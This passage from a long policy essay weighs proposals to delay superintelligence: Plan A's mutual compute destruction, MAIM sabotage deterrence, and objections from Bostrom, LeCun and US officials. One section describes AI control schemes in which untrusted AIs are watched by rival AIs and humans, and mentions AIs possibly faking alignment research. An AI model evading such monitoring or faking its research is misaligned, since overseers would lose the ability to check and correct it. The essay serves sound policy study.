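The collapse of a deal could be more dangerous if the deal had let companies build ever larger data centres for ten years. The race would resume with far more chips than in 2029 and dozens of companies near the frontier. Carlsmith also warns of such an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a period of restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

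Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". American companies would build new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where China could easily bomb them, and China's new data centres would be in places such as Canada, where the United States could do the same. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the new chips, and neither would keep what it had gained from the build-up. Another reason Plan A favours progress through chips is that algorithmic advances couldn't be undone this way, since researchers would still remember them.

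A reader objected that Mongolia's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts, roughly enough for two of today's largest data centres. The reply was that AI would need new power stations wherever the data centres stood, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia.

A harder problem is that bombing would affect only the chips whose location the other side knew. If both countries lost most of their declared compute, a secret cluster of 500,000 H100s could then be among the largest in the world. The paper makes almost the same point against a rival proposal to dismantle the chip industry. It says a hidden project with 100,000 chips would confer little advantage while everyone else had plenty of compute, but might confer a large one if everyone else had given theirs up.

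### Whether the two governments would agree

Alexander thinks China would have good reasons to sign. Its leaders also fear disruption and cannot rule out a catastrophe, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the tie would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, because Plan A gives China the algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China.

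The authors have answered this only for China. When a reader asked why Xi Jinping's inner circle would accept a plan that reduced its own power, the authors replied that these leaders would be in more danger if the United States won the race. For the United States, the scenario assumes a wise president. That is legitimate in a recommendation, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to get the ten years.

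Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic restraint and more pessimistic about international agreements. He worries that badly designed restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still thinks governments should at least make themselves able to stop if the evidence of danger becomes stronger. Someone who admits that survival might require a slowdown, but rejects every means of slowing down, is in effect planning to die if one is needed.

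### What people would have to do with the time

Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare". In a summary of a podcast interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox say the decade is for solving alignment, distributing the benefits of AI and preventing the concentration of power. Of these, alignment matters most for the deadline, because the plan ends with governments trusting AIs.

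The work starts with AIs that nobody fully trusts, so engineers would rely on control, meaning safeguards that prevent an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything it did and report suspicious behaviour to people, who would also read its written reasoning. Testers would keep trying to break the safeguards. Alexander doesn't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before one exists.

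Researchers would first use these AIs to find ways to make them honest enough to do alignment research without faking it. Vast numbers of copies could then work on the main alignment problem. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years, perhaps leading to a new kind of AI whose good behaviour people could prove mathematically. He allows about ten years for the whole effort, but the scenario has only five years between the start of the pause and the handover.

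Such a pause is a gamble on the research succeeding before the deal fails. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, r₁ the risk if the deal lasts as long as planned, and r₂ the risk if it collapses early. If the deal lasts with probability s, the pause reduces the risk when

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂ < r₀.

Suppose r₀ is 50% and r₂ is 60%, which is higher because more companies would be near the frontier after a collapse. If the research would bring the risk down to 10%, the pause is worth trying as long as the deal has more than a 20% chance of lasting. If the research would bring the risk down only to 45%, the deal needs more than a 67% chance. If the research would achieve nothing, the pause increases the risk however reliable the deal is. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of the extra years. People who would otherwise have died in 2030 get another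 ten years even if the research fails. But some people may die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured.

### If the research is not finished in time

Some readers doubted that people would still be in charge after years alongside millions of human-level AIs. The authors replied that governments should pause at a lower capability level if control stopped working before the AIs matched top experts. If alignment took longer than expected, the same scenario would stretch over more years.

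Both replies use up time the plan is meant to save. Weaker AIs would presumably do the research more slowly, and a longer pause would run into the early 2040s, when a secret project might succeed. The governments would then have to choose between waiting longer and relying on AIs they had not finished checking.

The authors hope that new technology will remove this deadline. They expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make them very confident that no secret project exists. One author puts the chance of reliable lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world where AIs match top experts. If the detectors work, officials could prove that they are not cheating, and the 14-year limit would no longer apply.

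The handover is meant to remove the other deadlines. Human leaders would still make policy, but aligned AIs would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and could stop anyone from undermining the arrangement. Alexander says that if these AIs needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that long. So researchers only have to produce AIs that can safely be trusted with this much power, rather than align superintelligence within the decade. But a mistake in producing those AIs might be impossible to reverse.

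The authors also discuss a longer shutdown, Plan S. They consider it a serious proposal and possibly a better one, but they expect the agreement to break down eventually. One critic would prepare for that by destroying chip factories and a large share of existing chips, the option Scher and colleagues rejected. He thinks governments could negotiate another halt during the 10 to 20 years it would take to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. The authors agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, apart from the danger of secret projects.

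People also disagree about how the extra decades would be used. Some supporters of a long halt would use genetic engineering to produce more intelligent people, who might be better at solving alignment. Kokotajlo's team doubts that enough parents would choose this to raise the intelligence of a whole population in less than about 40 years. The critic who would destroy the factories thinks a century without advanced AI would be useful anyway, because countries might become more democratic and peaceful, as Europe has since 1926. Plan A does not expect a deal to last that long, and says the delay would achieve much less if the deal broke down before people had done much useful work with stronger AIs.

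## The case for deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

Plan A and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues both depend on the United States and China agreeing to slow down. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, could begin without any agreement. Each government would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give its rival superintelligence first. Each would hold back because it expected the other to carry out the threat.

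Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The proposal was partly a forecast that governments would threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommended it. The three wanted to make those threats more orderly and less likely to end in war. The proposal drew much criticism over the next few months, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to most of it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

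### Why a government might attack

A government that sees a rival close to building superintelligence has a reason to stop the project early, because it is in mortal danger whether or not the rival can control the system. The rival could use the system to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including missile defences that make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. It could also lose control of the system, which could then kill everyone. Promises would not reassure the threatened government much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

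The gap between the two countries' AI matters more to the government than how capable either one's AI is. In 2025 the United States was probably only months ahead of China, which is little reason to start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the gap could widen suddenly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research by themselves. If those AIs did ten years of research in one year, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace.

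The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and threats against things unrelated to AI. A government would start with milder responses, which are cheaper and give the rival a chance to back down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds assassinations and nuclear detonations, and considers the extreme steps far less likely than the mild ones.

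The proposal also includes measures to keep a dispute from escalating by accident. Governments would tell each other in advance which activities they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and let each other check what the chips were doing, so that nobody attacked a site that only served chatbot users. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects too heavily, because the threat of sabotage would not deter a project that nobody could sabotage. Plan A proposes building new data centres within easy reach of the other side's bombs for the same reason.

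### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither attacked. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a rival's project succeeds rather than retaliate afterwards, because a rival that already has superintelligence may be too strong to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

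Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM has none of them to the same degree. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see who fired and be almost certain of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer could never prove who was behind it.

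They are right that several of the seven features matter only for retaliation. But a government that acts first, unlike one that only retaliates, has to judge how close its rival is to success. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War arrangement. He thinks peace held because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be permanently ready to do so.

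### What the threat needs in order to work

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, which come down to four main requirements. A government must be able to see what its rival is doing. The rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a recognisable red line. Sabotage must do enough damage to make the attempt pointless. The rival must also believe that the government is able and willing to carry it out. MIRI adds that the rival's leaders must care about what they stand to lose, which is usually a safe assumption, though fear or ambition could make them accept unusual risks.

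### Seeing the rival's project

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to observe, but they are an imperfect guide to progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had relied on better algorithms and used much less hardware than its American competitors. Arnold also expects work on superintelligence to be spread over too many laboratories and sites for intelligence services to watch closely.

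A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. The second mistake may be more common than one might expect, because real bids would be rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a recursion in a given year, and its opponent's spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it had started one and 5% if it had not. With these invented figures, about 73% of alarms would be false. A government that considered domination by its rival four times as bad as the likely consequences of an attack would still attack after every alarm.

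Arnold describes how this could escalate. If one side thinks the other is about to attack, it may want to attack first, and both sides know this. Spying makes the problem worse because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A government might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say it is true of any race to superintelligence, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces it. A government that has publicly committed itself to sabotage has less freedom to wait for better evidence, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

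Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to allow them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government could not see a project well enough to threaten it until it had the inspections that the threat was meant to secure. The government could threaten something more visible instead, such as ordinary AI services or targets outside the industry, but states tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

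Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage, which intelligence services conduct anyway, and move on to inspections later. They wrote in September 2025 that security at most laboratories was remarkably lax. Arnold thinks this mainly helps China. American services would find it much harder to get inside Chinese companies, which have close ties to their government, although those companies publish many of their models. If Arnold is right, deterrence would not be fully mutual in the first phase of MAIM.

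### Red lines and the speed of progress

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But automation is likely to come gradually. If AIs did 60% of a company's research one year and 70% the next, it would be hard to say in which year a rival should attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because each step is too small to justify a war. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often make a model more capable after its main training. A foreign government would know less than the developers do.

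In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threat. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would get a Russian pilot shot down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would not respond.

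Both examples, however, involve an event that everyone can recognise, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. A company that gives its models slightly more of the research to do each month may not realise that it is provoking anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that mild sabotage could serve as a warning, but this would work only if the company realised it had been sabotaged and could tell why, which usually requires knowing who did it. A covert attack that looks like a technical fault may still do damage, but the company would not know that it was being warned to stop.

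MIRI also worries that a recursion could be over before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Delaney notes that very slow progress would also be a problem, because the United States might never get far enough ahead for China to feel threatened. Mazarr expects slow and uneven progress, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. On that view, there would be no single moment at which an attack made sense.

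MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Spies and satellites can detect both, and a rival that crossed such a line would still have a lot of work to do, which would leave time to respond. However, the earlier line would also delay other benefits of advanced AI.

An early line is easier to see but harder to defend with force. Few leaders would risk war over a chip factory if they thought superintelligence was ten years away. Such a line would also come late, because companies already run clusters of 100,000 chips or more. A government would have to make its rival give up something it already has, which is usually harder than preventing the rival from getting it.

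### How much damage sabotage would do

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can clearly disrupt frontier AI. Frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

MIRI doubts that this would be enough. After a successful attack on a training run, developers could go back to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware rarely reach all of it, and the owners can switch off the rest while they look for the cause. Even Stuxnet, the best-known cyberweapon against a nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed their progress. The sample was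 small and the sabotage was simulated, but nobody has better evidence on AI projects.

Sabotage that only slows a project can delay it for years without preventing it from finishing. If attacks erase six months of progress every year, two years of work take four years, and if they erase nine months, the same work takes eight. To stop the project, the attackers would have to undo the work as fast as the researchers did it, for as long as the rival kept trying.

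The rival would also adapt. Wildeford and Delaney expect it to rebuild what it had lost, spread its training over many sites or move into hardened underground facilities. A determined government could do all this while threatening massive retaliation against any saboteur. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

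Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money that the rival could have spent on research. It would also reveal the rival's intentions, and other states could respond while the work was under way. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the proposal, suggests threatening a large underground data centre as soon as a country tries to build one. This could work against an obvious bunker, but it is less clear what a government should do about a company that improves its security a little every year, since the company has good reason to do so just to keep out criminals.

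"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. MAIM conflicts with that aim because a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese intelligence is likely to be open to other thieves. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt, but a company with a valuable model would need a very good reason to agree.

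Some researchers at RAND recommend the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. These plans may make war less likely, but they would make it harder to stop superintelligence by force.

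### Whether anyone would believe the threat

In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller asked why a state would stop at all, since giving up its project would leave it in roughly the same position as having a rival destroy it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 times as much to a state as the project costs. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state should go ahead even with a 1% chance of getting past the saboteurs.

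To deter such a government, its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. MIRI thinks this would push MAIM towards attacks on targets outside AI, which are more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without deterring everyone. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on defences and might choose safer ways of developing AI. A government also has more reason to stop if its rival combines the threat with an offer to stop too, because the agreement would protect it from the rival's superintelligence.

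The country making the threat has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missile strikes on American soil would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war, and if officials in Washington expected this, they would ignore the threat.

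Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change. Most people now see a training run as ordinary business and would be outraged by a missile strike on a data centre, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Once governments understand what superintelligence could do, they may see an attempt to build it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence.

This makes the threat depend on what leaders believe about AI, and the same beliefs could lead to war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, finds that the danger of such an attack depends heavily on whether leaders expect AI to be very powerful, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Leaders have no reason to make the threats that MAIM needs unless they expect this, but if they are convinced of it, they might attack too early or decide that winning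 the race is worth almost any risk.

So far there is little sign of a working deterrent. In April 2025, MIRI asked why governments were not already going beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition rather than a sudden and lasting defeat. This may be starting to change. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, though this falls well short of a threat to attack the data centres.

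Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying all three gives about a 25% chance that China would make the United States give up the race, compared with a 42% chance (the product of the first two) that it would delay American AI by at least six months. These are one researcher's guesses, though he takes both MAIM and its critics seriously.

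The scheme may be harder to apply to Russia than to China. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry, so other states cannot restrain it by threatening its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that such a country might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

### Time for a negotiated order

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until governments can move to an arrangement with better verification. They do not claim that it could last for ever. In their view, threats would come first because governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason. Delaney agrees that verification would determine whether the standoff lasted for years or decades. Without it, each side would be tempted to build superintelligence in secret before the other did.

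MAIM is also narrower than a ban on superintelligence, because it gives a state a reason to attack only when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace and both trusted their safety methods, they could build superintelligence at about the same time without either having much reason to sabotage the other. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay even counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft may preserve the balance of power, but it gives a second country the model.

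Better methods would weaken the threat over time, since a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide and scatter. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted verification to help with this in the distant future, but Arnold objects that those tools do not exist yet and may not arrive in time. The comment suggests that countries could agree to keep their chips in a few large sites even when they no longer had to. They would then be limiting AI development by treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

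## The case that prevention would fail or cost too much

Treaties, timed halts and threats of sabotage all rest on the belief that governments can delay superintelligence for at least some years. Opponents make two separate arguments. The first, which even a supporter of a ban could accept, is that prevention cannot last because some government or company will go ahead anyway. The second is that prevention should not last even if it could, because people would lose too much and the enforcers would gain too much power.

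### A state that stops falls behind

Leading American politicians argued in September 2026 that a pause would fail. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Five days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should not impose an emergency moratorium because China would overtake the United States (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also said companies can slow down by themselves if they want to, and that he rejected a transnational regulator. At the end of the month he welcomed an accord in which the companies made voluntary safety commitments (*Speaker Johnson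 Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

Washington worries that China would catch up during a slowdown. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think Beijing worries that China would fall further behind (*The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, 2026). Each laboratory also worries that it would lose ground to its competitors.

This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone. Scher and colleagues agree, and expect that a Chinese company would catch up within months. The argument is much weaker against a halt that both countries observe, since neither would then give up its position. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, points out that Bessent's remark depends on China refusing to cooperate, and it sees some signs that China might cooperate. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, and a rogue system that caused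 chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. But China's state broadcaster has set conditions for talks. It wants the two sides to separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and it wants the United States to show that any rules bind American companies too.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, and that Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the talks include no commitment to slow development. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. The claim that China won't pause is therefore still a guess,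 which the talks so far have not tested.

### A large prize and more states able to win it

Bessent also gave a reason why a government might refuse to stop. He said nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Leaders who believe this have a strong motive to cheat and will expect their rivals to cheat too. They also have a strong motive to accept inspections, because reliably staying level with their rivals would protect them from the outcome they fear most. Which motive is stronger depends largely on whether they could catch a rival cheating in time.

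The problem gets worse if chips and methods spread. If two states can build superintelligence, and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking the ban in any year, the ban has even odds of lasting 69 years. With 20 equally reliable states, it has even odds of lasting seven years. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the example shows how a ban could fail sooner as more states become able to break it, even if no government becomes less trustworthy.

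### Banning something nobody knows how to build

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the debate starts from a mistake and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul in October, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction*, in Korean). He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He thinks today's models understand the physical world poorly and that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI.

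On this view, a ban is premature because legislators would be writing rules for a machine whose design nobody knows. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

A compute cap partly avoids this objection because it prohibits large training runs, which already exist. But if superintelligence requires a different kind of system, the cap might not cover the dangerous project, as Scher and colleagues concede, and might still stop a great deal of harmless work.

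LeCun's confidence that progress will be gradual is harder to share. He told the Seoul audience that current AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the main skills AI research requires, so they are the exceptions most likely to make progress less gradual. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has spent years warning the public about the dangers that LeCun dismisses. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he calls LeCun a friend and says the two have often debated these questions.

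Whether prevention can hold depends on five factual questions:

- Can governments keep the necessary chips and methods scarce, and see who has them?
- Would the United States and China both accept limits, and could each detect cheating early enough to respond?
- Can export controls and sanctions hold back a state that refuses?
- If they cannot, would an attack end its programme or only delay it?
- Would the governments that imposed the ban keep it through changes of leadership and pressure from companies?

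The answers may well be yes for ten years and no for eighty.

### Risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the subject, has made the most careful argument that prevention should not last. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, who will certainly die without it. About 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure most of what kills them.

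He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

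which is true for any x below 97%. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A government can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p × e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

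(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and research reduces it by a tenth each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years. By that point the risk has fallen to about 19%, but each person has had a 21% chance of dying during the wait. Waiting another year would lose more expected life than the added safety would save.

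### What the model implies for an endless halt

An endless halt leaves people with their 40 years. In the basic model, that is the best choice only if the risk stays above 97% for ever. But the result changes a lot if people care less about years in the distant future, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows by discounting each future year of life by 3% annually. Without any safety progress, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. The best waiting times for a starting risk of 50% are:

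| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life twice as good after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

If safety research goes reasonably well, the three versions give similar answers, a halt of between three and eleven years. If it goes badly, the answer ranges from no halt to a permanent one, depending on how people value a long or pleasant future. On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent ban makes sense only if research on making superintelligence safe is hard enough to make no progress at all, though a wait of 142 years would be permanent for everyone now alive.

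A more elaborate version of the model supports a late halt, because Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can study a finished system. He would move quickly until one exists, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead stop development well before that stage. Bostrom's approach also requires people to keep a dangerous system under control while they study it, a risk that Plan A avoids by pausing earlier.

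### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Supporters of a halt object more generally that the model includes only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, humanity would lose very little of what it could have through a delay of a few decades, but all of it through extinction. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out, and notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be justified on this wider view. A reply under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. He also says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

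In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. In Bostrom's model, self-interest also favors taking more risk, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. An 80-year-old head of state who thought only of himself would launch advanced AI much sooner than most of his citizens should want. Treaty supporters therefore have a reason not to leave the decision to individual leaders.

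They also dispute how much people would lose from a halt. Under the draft treaty, people would keep the AI they already have, and researchers could still use specialised systems to discover drugs. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that better medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his shorter waiting times depend partly on it not happening.

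The economic loss is harder to dismiss. Bostrom fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight over a fixed stock of wealth. A halt would not take away what people already have, but investors have spent vast sums expecting more capable models, and some would lose heavily. Plan A would cause a smaller economic loss than MIRI's treaty because it lets AI keep improving for several years.

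These replies do little to support a permanent ban. Yudkowsky, Soares and Scher all expect people to build superintelligence eventually, so they can say that a ban only delays the benefits. Aguirre, who would leave some systems unbuilt, has to argue that people can get most of the benefits from safer tools or that the rest are not worth having.

### Surveillance and lasting power

A government that wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence has to know what everyone with enough chips is doing. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement system could push the world toward totalitarianism. He sees the greatest danger in a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue in any country if the ban turned out to be a mistake. But loose enforcement would let the least cooperative states continue development while everyone else stopped.

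Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would watch large clusters and a few thousand researchers, not the general public. That is a fair description of the first years. But if better methods halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous model every two years, a project that takes 16,000 H100s at the start would take about 16 after two decades, and inspectors would have to look into ordinary offices and university basements. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a ten-year halt but strong against a hundred-year one, unless governments can also stop the methods from improving. Doing so might itself take the authoritarian measures that Alexander fears.

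Supporters also point out that racing ahead could concentrate power more than any inspectorate would. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might not need anyone else's consent, and one that lost control of it would have lost that power to the machine. Citizens would have at least some chance of abolishing an inspectorate. That chance depends on who commands it, and the draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge.

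### Secret and careless developers

A halt might also change who does the work. Bostrom expects some developers to go underground or move to less scrupulous organisations and less cooperative states. If a government exempted its armed forces, AI development would become more military and less open to public scrutiny, the people in charge could more easily use AI to seize power, and safety research might be worse.

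To avoid these dangers, Yudkowsky would allow no exemption for governments or armies, and Bostrom agrees that a verified ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some of them. Supporters can add that a secret project would be short of chips and, on the AI Futures Project's estimate, would need more than a decade. Still, the people running it would already have decided to break the law, and they could not ask outside experts to check their work. A halt slows the most reckless developers but also increases the chance that one of them finishes first.

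### A pause that nobody ends

Bostrom also worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. When the launch date arrived, officials might decide to wait a little longer, and their successors could do the same. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion might keep postponing indefinitely.

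Governments could guard against this with a clause that loosens the limits once developers meet an agreed safety standard. Bostrom thinks such a rule is better than an outright ban in theory, but expects the standard to be hard to write. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues instead requires both the United States and China to agree before the ban is lifted, so either government could keep it in place for every country still in the treaty, even after the other had decided that superintelligence was safe to build.

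## Whether chips and know-how can stay scarce and visible

A compute cap gets weaker every year that it stays the same, because algorithmic progress lets developers get more ability out of each operation.

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the cap is 10²⁴, as in MIRI's treaty. The ability is out of legal reach by a factor of 100. If better methods divide the compute it needs by g each year, a developer can train it within the cap after

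t = ln(100) / ln(g) years.

This takes about 4.2 years at g = 3 and about 11.4 years at g = 1.5. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

The result also depends on the initial gap between the cap and the compute needed, which nobody knows for superintelligence. If superintelligence would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, the cap would hold for about 10.5 years at g = 3. The gap is much smaller for abilities that already exist. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times the cap. At g = 3, another developer could match R1 within the cap about 15 months after its January 2025 release.

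Cheaper chips make the cap harder to enforce. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year. The treaty would let anyone keep the capacity of 16 H100s unmonitored. If that growth continued, this capacity would cost about $9,000 in 2035 instead of $500,000, so far more people could afford it. This is one reason the treaty would restrict research on better AI chips.

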